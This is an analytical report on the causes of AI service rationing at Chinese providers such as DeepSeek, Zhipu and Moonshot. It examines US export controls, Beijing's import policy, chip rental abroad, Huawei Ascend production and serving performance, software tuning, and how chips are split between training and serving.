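| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Memory speed matters most in decode, when the chip generates an answer. If each model parameter takes up one byte, the chip performs about two operations per user in the batch for every byte it fetches. In the time an H20 takes to fetch a byte, it can perform 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations, enough for 37 users. An H100 can perform about 590, enough for 295 users.

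With fewer than 37 users in the batch, memory speed limits both chips and the H20 is about a fifth faster, but with several hundred users the H100 is up to 6.7 times faster. The exact numbers differ in practice because the calculation leaves out users' stored conversations and because large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A provider often can't use very large batches, because its users want quick answers and long conversations fill the memory. Under those conditions, an H20 can do much of the work of a chip that costs more and that US rules bar from China.

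The H20 is much worse than the H100 at reading prompts, which depends on computing speed. A provider with only H20s would need almost seven times as many chips for that work as one with H100s. Caching reduces the problem, especially for coding agents, whose input comes mostly from the cache.

A limit on computing speed therefore restricts training more than serving. But later US rules also covered memory. The April 2025 licence requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, and the January 2026 rule excludes chips with memory faster than 6.5 TB/s. Even a rule that affected only training chips would reduce serving capacity, because a company that can't get better chips for training will use some of its serving chips instead. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the same type of chip it later used to serve the model.

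### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's results show how much Chinese policy mattered. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before Washington's licence requirement cut off sales. In the quarter that ended in October, it could get licences again, but Beijing had warned Chinese companies against the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

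Nvidia's H200 also sold poorly in China at first. Chinese customs officers blocked it in January 2026, and although Washington had licensed more buyers by July, deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August Beijing began to approve some imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips.

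Those approvals required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, though American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 H200s, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which counts as part of China under US export rules but has its own customs system, so a company could satisfy both governments by keeping its chips there. However, Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

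Sales nevertheless rose quickly. In late August Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, around 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to serve all its users at peak in February 2025. Some may have been sitting unused in Hong Kong for lack of power, and the only recipients named in August were two of China's largest companies.

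China was still refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the site that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang was back in the job by 4 December, but in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) do not expect a return to the old arrangements.

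The American licences apparently still exist. On 2 December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated their withdrawal as a step Washington might still take. But the licences are of little use because Nvidia, the only company that makes the H200, will not ship it to China. In early December 2026 a Chinese provider apparently could not order a new data-centre chip from Nvidia even if both governments approved.

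### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips in other countries, either by buying them for a foreign subsidiary or by renting time on someone else's. Buying became possible in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on global chip sales, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments*. On 31 May 2026, BIS told sellers that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate (Quartz, 2026). BIS did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it is unclear how many companies had bought chips in the meantime.

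Chinese companies could still legally rent chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, points out that American licences limited how many H200s a Chinese customer could buy, but nothing limited how many chips it could rent. It could even rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rental abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

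Chinese companies seem to have rented chips abroad mainly for training. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. Serving mainland users from Malaysia is harder, because Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad and the distance slows every reply. Renting can still ease a shortage at home, because a developer that trains in Malaysia can use its chips in China to answer users, and it can serve foreign API customers from abroad.

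A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts most of this. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's computing speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, a third of DeepSeek's peak serving fleet in February 2025. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future chips.

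BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. On 23 November, the US government also added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Megaspeed had been providing Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

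The new rule came too late to have caused the rationing of 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek began limiting free users on 15 November, four days before the rule took effect. Martin Lau of Tencent said that because of the rule "everyone is actually having less compute", but he was talking mainly about the schedule for training Tencent's next models.

American companies can apparently still run open-weight Chinese models for their own customers, since the rule covers computing power for companies based in China. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping those models spread. This moves some foreign demand off Chinese developers' own chips, but the developers may earn nothing from it to spend on new servers.

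### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them, and US controls restrict those manufacturers too. The controls bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making AI chips for Huawei. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes fewer good chips at a higher cost. In October 2023 Washington imposed similar limits on 13 more Chinese entities that develop AI chips, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

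Huawei got around the ban for a time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that it obtained about 3 million dies (pieces of finished silicon) from TSMC through another Chinese company. RAND estimates that these dies could provide as much computing power as a million H100s. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every die ends up in a working chip, and each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory.

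High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Three non-Chinese companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in a 2026 report that China could not have a competitive AI industry without importing memory and chipmaking equipment and renting restricted American chips abroad. The committee campaigns for tighter controls, but Huawei's output is consistent with its conclusion about manufacturing.

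IFP expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to June testimony by Feith, of the Hudson Institute. IFP put American production at about 6.89 million. A B300 has roughly 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100, so RAND's estimate for the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC in Taiwan comes to about 400,000 B300s. That is at least two and a half years of Huawei's production at the rate IFP expected for 2026.

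#### Did the Ascend 950 arrive?

DeepSeek had expected relief from Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes in the second half of 2026. Feith noted in June that one version of the chip, the 950PR, had already been on the market for three months. But Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading prompts, and its memory is less than half as fast as the H20's. The version meant for writing answers, the 950DT, was not due until the fourth quarter, and neither was the full-size supernode, which links 8,192 chips.

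DeepSeek's price increase in August is weaker evidence of a delay at Huawei because, by Huawei's own schedule, the most useful systems would not have been ready by then. They could hardly have been serving many users by 15 November either, when DeepSeek told free users it was short of computing power.

It is unclear whether Huawei has since delivered them in quantity. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its later chips at its annual conference in September, but that is not evidence of delivery. DeepSeek's allocation was modest in any case, since the 16,000 chips it was reportedly assigned would fill only about two full-size supernodes.

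### Global scarcity and smaller budgets

Chinese companies would have to wait for chips even if no government restricted their purchases, because lifting the restrictions would not immediately increase supply. When Nvidia gave up its Chinese sales, Kress said that the backlog of orders for its newer chips would protect its revenue. Memory is scarce too. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026.

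Chinese providers would also have had less to spend than many other chip buyers. Kyle Chan, a China researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that both export controls and limited capital constrained Chinese developers, particularly start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025.

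But companies can also spend little because there aren't enough chips to buy. In 2025 Tencent gave this reason for its own low spending, and Liang reportedly expected the same problem at DeepSeek. Alibaba's budget has also grown. Its capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. At that rate it would spend its original three-year budget of 380 billion yuan in less than two years.

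### How much computing power each country has

| Source | What the estimate compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, via Feith | Production in 2026, US against Huawei | 43 to 111 times as much in the US |
| Somala and Bye | Total computing power produced, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 times as much at Nvidia |
| AI Futures Project | All AI computing power, US against China | About 5 times as much in the US |
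| Rhodium Group | Computing power in the US against all that Chinese companies can use, in 2027 | 7 times as much if Washington allows rental through US cloud companies; 12 times, up from 6, with strict enforcement |

Like Somala and Bye, IFP multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each. IFP's high estimate for Huawei is 2.6 times its low one, which shows how little outsiders know about Huawei's production. Somala and Bye's figure is closer to IFP's than it looks, because they compare Huawei only with Nvidia, while IFP includes chips from other American companies. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of American output, Somala and Bye's ratio implies about 165,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei, close to the top of IFP's range.

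The gap in production is far wider than the gap in total computing power. If China had to rely on Huawei's current output, the United States would have much more than five times China's computing power. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, also make AI chips, but a large share of China's computing power must have come from abroad, through legal purchases, rental, the TSMC dies and smuggling.

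The number of chips smuggled into China may alone be very large. Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of networking and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. No one can check such a figure against customs records, and it depends heavily on the assumed power per chip.

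These totals are also a rough guide to serving capacity. They mostly measure computing speed, which understates how well a chip like the H20 can generate answers. They don't show who has the chips or how many are being used to train models.

### Would providers have more chips without US controls?

The answer depends partly on whether Beijing's policy would have been the same. The two governments' restrictions overlapped for only part of the time that providers were rationing their services.

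| Period | What Washington allowed | What Beijing allowed | Rationing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until April 2025 | H20, but not the H800 or better | No known block | DeepSeek's top-up suspension |
| April–July 2025 | No new H20 sales | No known block | Slow service at DeepSeek |
| August 2025 to mid-August 2026 | H20, then H200, under licence | Discouraged, then blocked | Zhipu's sales cap, Alibaba's withdrawn plan, Moonshot's sales halt |
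| Mid-August to mid-November 2026 | H200 under licence | Some imports, mostly kept outside the mainland | DeepSeek's peak prices, Moonshot's October limits |
| Since mid-November 2026 | Licences remain, but Nvidia is not shipping; rental restricted | Unclear | DeepSeek's limits on free users |

The table is strong evidence that US restrictions alone did not cause the shortage. Most of the rationing in 2026 happened while Nvidia had permission to sell the H200 and Beijing was refusing most of them. If Washington had lifted its remaining restrictions that January, Beijing might have blocked faster chips as well. Chinese companies would also have been limited by money. If they spent a quarter as much on chips as American companies and had a fifth as much computing power, their smaller budgets could explain most of the gap. Anthropic also ran short of capacity, although it faced no controls.

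Zhipu is an exception to that timeline because the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. From then on it needed a special licence for American technology, regardless of the rules for other Chinese buyers. It could still rent from a Chinese cloud company, but those companies were also short of chips.

Chinese companies bought large quantities of chips when they could, which is the first reason to blame the export controls for their shortage. They bought $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the last quarter before the 2025 restrictions, and $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter when Beijing relaxed its import block. Some were also willing to use smuggled chips, despite the legal risks and lack of manufacturer support. They would not have done this if they already had enough chips or lacked the money to buy more.

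Rhodium's scenarios give a rough idea of how much computing power the remaining routes provide. If Washington strictly enforced its limits on rental and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead in computing power would double in 2027, from 6 times to 12. That is the effect of closing routes that were still partly open in 2026, and it excludes the computing power China had already lost to the controls since 2022, such as the H100s it never bought or the chips TSMC could not make for Huawei.

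Beijing's import policy was also partly a response to American export controls. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but Washington's repeated rule changes gave it a much better reason not to depend on Nvidia. Without the controls, it might not have blocked the H200.

The controls probably reduced capacity even given Beijing's policy, because chips last for years. Beijing is not known to have blocked Nvidia's chips between October 2022 and the summer of 2025, and Chinese companies were buying as many as Washington would allow. Without the controls, they could have bought H100s and more H800s in those years, and many of those chips would still have been running when Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek ran short in 2026.

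## Engineering limits and the choice between serving and training

A company with enough chips can still turn customers away because its software uses each chip inefficiently or its managers keep too many chips for research. Both problems could occur even if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia since 2022.

### How far software can stretch the same chips

In August 2026 LMSYS published the most detailed public account of how much tuning can add. Engineers, including two teams at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on machines with eight H20 chips each. They used H20s with 96 GB of memory to process prompts and H20s with 141 GB to generate answers.

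V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The engineers spread the experts over 32 chips, which then had to exchange data constantly. If one chip held several heavily used experts, the others had to wait for it. Placing copies of those experts on more than one chip raised output per chip by 13.5%. Merging two steps of the calculation raised it by 44%, because the chip no longer had to write an intermediate result to memory and read it back.

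They also saved memory by storing the experts in fewer bits and keeping a more compact record of each conversation. That left room for 3.9 times as many tokens, so each chip could handle four requests of a million tokens each instead of one.

All this tuning raised output per chip 2.2-fold for short prompts. Serving more users still meant slower answers, as these figures for the tuned system with 4,000-token prompts show.

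| Requests per chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 | 59 | 236 |
| 8 | 52 | 418 |
| 16 | 35 | 564 |
| 32 | 22 | 703 |

Raising the number of requests a chip handles at once from eight to 32 increases its total output by 68%, but each user's answer arrives less than half as fast. At the slowest setting, users get answers at about the speed DeepSeek's users did in February 2025.

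Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured how quickly such improvements came by testing public serving software from the day V4 was released. AMD's 100-fold improvement started from one or two tokens per second for each user, which is too slow for any real service. V4-Pro ran well on Nvidia's chips from the first day, so the gains were smaller. Output from the B300 tripled in less than a week with one serving program. By 5 June, six weeks after launch, the B200 produced about 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of electricity.

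Untuned software does the most harm at launch, when interest is highest. If tuning later triples output per chip, the provider has only a third of its eventual capacity at first. This may have contributed to the trouble Zhipu and Moonshot had after their launches. However, a developer can tune the software for its own model before releasing it, so Zhipu's and Moonshot's systems were probably better tuned than the public programs SemiAnalysis tested.

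Gains from tuning don't last long when demand keeps growing. OpenRouter's traffic was doubling about every 11 weeks. At that rate, growth would use up a 2.2-fold gain in less than 13 weeks, and the provider would then need another gain of the same size or more chips.

### Serving on Huawei's Ascend

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with two hours of figures from its live service. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网科技. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial traffic.

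So Huawei had delivered at least some 950DTs by December. The performance figures are per chip and don't reveal how many DeepSeek has.

Each chip could read about 26,000 tokens of new input per second, or 929,600 counting cached input. The second number is the first divided by 2.8%, the share of input not in the cache, so it leaves out any work the chip does on cached input. It is more accurate to say that caching spares the chip most of the work than to conclude, as 大G看科技 (2026) does in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, that caching lets a chip do 35 times as much.

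DeepSeek also compared the Ascend with an unnamed rival chip. At 80% load and off-peak prices, an Ascend brought in 117.9 yuan an hour and the rival brought in 318.1 yuan. 赵 (2026) infers in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, based on the hardware requirements in DeepSeek's code.

With few users, the two chips are almost equally fast. According to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an Ascend generated a single answer at 94% of the rival's speed, but its total throughput was only 33% of the rival's for processing prompts and 42% for generating answers. A 钛媒体 column, *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, puts the gap at 7% with eight users and 64% with 256. LMSYS found something similar with a single user, for whom an H20 generated 271 tokens per second and a B300 generated 384, although the B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak computing speed.

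A provider with weaker chips can therefore still give fast answers by admitting fewer users, and those left out hit a quota or see a "server busy" message.

By DeepSeek's revenue figures, replacing one rival chip takes 2.7 Ascends. Liang reportedly put the ratio at four to one, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates three to five Ascends for each B300. At 2.7 to one, the 16,000 Ascends that Huawei reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could do the work of about 5,900 rival chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

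The comparison covers one model for two hours, and the 80% load is an assumption. DeepSeek has an interest in making its Huawei service look good, which makes it more believable when it admits that the Ascend earns little more than a third as much as the rival.

Better software may not close much of this gap. According to 赵, by late November DeepSeek's code for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, used 98.5% of the Ascend's computing power when reading prompts and 86.1% when writing answers. DeepSeek may still be able to improve scheduling and other parts of the system, but it cannot get much more out of attention without more chips.

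#### The cost of running two kinds of chip

Not everyone can get such results from Huawei's hardware. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running versions of V4-Flash on 16 older Ascend 910 chips with publicly available software. Yu had to apply 12 patches to Huawei's version of the program before the models worked correctly, and switched off several features that would have increased throughput. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported internal errors that crashed the program and forced a restart.

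That is one small installation using an earlier generation of chip, and a large provider would have more engineers to fix such problems, but employing them is part of the cost. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that ByteDance was hiring specialists in Nvidia's software for one role and preferred experience with Ascend or Cambricon, both Chinese lines of chips, for a second. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had to produce Ascend versions of six software packages, which it published on 30 September.

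Huawei also sells the 950 in several grades because many of the chips and memory stacks it makes fall short of the full specification. This lets Huawei use more of its output, but a provider that receives a mix of grades has to balance work between faster and slower chips.

DeepSeek has reduced these costs for others by publishing its code, which supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Ascend. Chinese companies with their own Ascends can now use it to serve DeepSeek's models at the same quality, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026). The code came out too late to ease any of the rationing up to November.

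### Failures that more chips would not fix

Some breakdowns have nothing to do with the number of chips. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, included a component built for models with an internal width of 4,096, but V4-Pro's width is 7,168. The program originally stopped with an error when someone tried to run V4-Pro, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the component. Shan and colleagues report that for more than a week, the program ran V4-Pro on its default settings and produced corrupted answers.

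Faults in login, billing or quota systems can also lock out users while the chips sit idle. A badly planned launch is different because more chips would help if they were already running that day, but a company that underestimates demand won't have ordered them.

Few Chinese providers have published detailed explanations of their failures. The table applies these distinctions to the causes they have given.

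| Incident | Cause the company gave | Would more chips have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek limits registration, January 2025 | Attacks | Partly, though filtering hostile traffic matters more |
| DeepSeek suspends top-ups, February 2025 | Limited server resources | Yes |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 rollout, February 2026 | Unexpected traffic, slow expansion and unclear rules | Yes for the slow rollout, no for the rules |
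| DeepSeek's overnight outage, March 2026 | None at the time | Probably not |
| Moonshot drains customers' allowances, April 2026 | Accounting error | No |
| Moonshot halts new subscriptions, July 2026 | Demand close to capacity | Yes |
| Moonshot limits K3.1 Pro requests, October 2026 | Its own settings | For the blocked requests, but not the wasted allowances |

Operational mistakes explain some of the worst days, but not the longest restrictions. A company can correct an accounting error overnight and refund its customers, so it would not normally refuse new subscribers or raise peak prices for months because of one.

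The two kinds of failure can also be hard to separate. Suppose a service needs 950 of its 1,000 chips at peak and a faulty update disables 100. The service is now 50 chips short, and users who resend failed requests add to the load. With 1,200 chips, it would still have had enough to meet demand, and users would not have noticed the fault. Spare chips also let engineers update more safely by keeping the old version running while they try the new one on a fraction of the traffic.

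The Ascend faults that Yu describes also involve both engineering and capacity. They appeared under sustained load, so users might have mistaken them for overload. One of Yu's remedies was to process fewer requests at once, which makes the service more stable but reduces its capacity.

DeepSeek's interruptions in 2026 may also have had more than one cause. The company blamed both a lack of capacity and a fragile system, but did not say how much each contributed.

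### Training, paid use and free chat

A company that trains its own models has to divide its chips among research and training, paying customers, and free users. It can reduce the competition for chips by shifting them between these uses at different times of day, as DeepSeek did in 2025. *Part II: How to understand China's LLMs as a business*, an early 2026 newsletter article based on conversations with unnamed people in the industry, describes this as one way Chinese companies cope with too few chips. But a large training run usually needs the same block of chips around the clock for weeks. If managers won't interrupt it, those chips are unavailable in the afternoon, when users need them most.

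DeepSeek's Ascend figures imply that using a chip for free chat instead of paid API traffic costs the company roughly 118 yuan ($17) an hour in lost revenue at off-peak prices, and twice that at peak. DeepSeek loses this revenue only if paying customers are waiting, which is usually the case in a shortage.

Interruptions for free users also do a developer less harm. An API customer may have built a product on the model, so an interruption affects that company's own customers too, and the company may move to another host permanently. A person using a free chatbot can try again later. According to *Part II*, Chinese companies sometimes slow the growth of new users, many of them free, to protect performance for existing users.

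DeepSeek limited its free app in November 2026 but left the API alone. In February 2025 it had done almost the opposite, suspending API top-ups while keeping the free chatbot open, which a company mainly interested in revenue would be unlikely to do.

The allocation explanation depends on whether companies can use the same chips for training and serving. Wu and colleagues believe that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for serving but rarely to pre-train large models. If a company cannot use an Ascend for a large training run, using it to serve users takes little computing power away from its researchers. DeepSeek reportedly planned to use all 160,000 of its new Ascends for serving and, as of September, had no plans to train on them.

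This weakens the case that research caused the rationing on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek could still have kept its Nvidia chips for training while free users waited. The conflict between serving and training may also return, since several sources cited by 赵 say DeepSeek will train its next generation of models on Huawei's next generation of chips.

#### When money is the limit

A company that could find plenty of chips to rent but had little money would also have to choose between serving users and training models. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800 in 2025, renting 1,000 chips costs about $17.5 million a year, a sixth of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. A start-up could easily decide not to rent chips that would only serve free users, and its users would then see the same quotas as if no chips had been available.

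Cost is a weaker explanation for turning away paying customers. DeepSeek has not published what an Ascend costs to run, but revenue of $17 an hour leaves a wide margin if the cost is near $2. Even at a quarter of that revenue, new chips would probably pay for themselves. A company might still hesitate to add chips if it had to sign a long lease and expected demand to fade, or if its subscriptions lost money on heavy users.

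### How a chip shortage strengthens both explanations

A shortage of chips makes the effects of research priorities and inefficient software much more visible to users. If a company launches a model on software that produces half as much output as it should, renting twice as many chips for a month is expensive but keeps users from noticing. A company that can't rent those chips has to ration use of the model.

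A company that can buy more chips and serve paying customers at a profit doesn't have to take those chips from its researchers. It can add servers until another one would be unprofitable. Each chip used to serve users leaves one fewer for training only if the company's total number of chips is fixed.

Scarcity also affects which companies have to make this choice. *Part II* relays stories of ByteDance paying breach-of-contract penalties to get chips that suppliers had promised to others, which left start-ups with less computing power. Another story is that ByteDance had not opened its API because its own products were already overloading its chips. ByteDance already had business customers for its AI services, so this may refer to a particular model. These stories are hearsay, but ByteDance would have little reason to pay such penalties if chips were easy to get.

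Some of the engineering problems also come from the shortage of chips. Yu lists supply as one reason companies use alternatives to Nvidia. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek might not have rewritten so much software for Ascend if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, though pressure from Beijing gave it another reason.

The V4 launch is the clearest case where software was probably not the main limit. Huawei's software supported the model from the first day, and DeepSeek was already serving part of its API on Huawei chips, according to Shan and colleagues. DeepSeek still expected V4-Pro's throughput to remain limited until Huawei shipped more hardware.

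But scarcity doesn't explain everything. Moonshot would have made its accounting error with any number of chips, and engineers at Nvidia, which makes the chips, introduced the TensorRT-LLM bug. Companies with far more computing power also reserve much of it for research. DeepSeek had so little interest in its chatbot that it might have given any extra chips to its researchers.

The Inner Mongolia data centre may help show how much DeepSeek's priorities explain its limits on free users. If Huawei delivers the 160,000 chips and DeepSeek then lifts the limits, a shortage of chips was probably the cause. If DeepSeek has spare chips and still keeps the limits, its reasons are more likely to be commercial.
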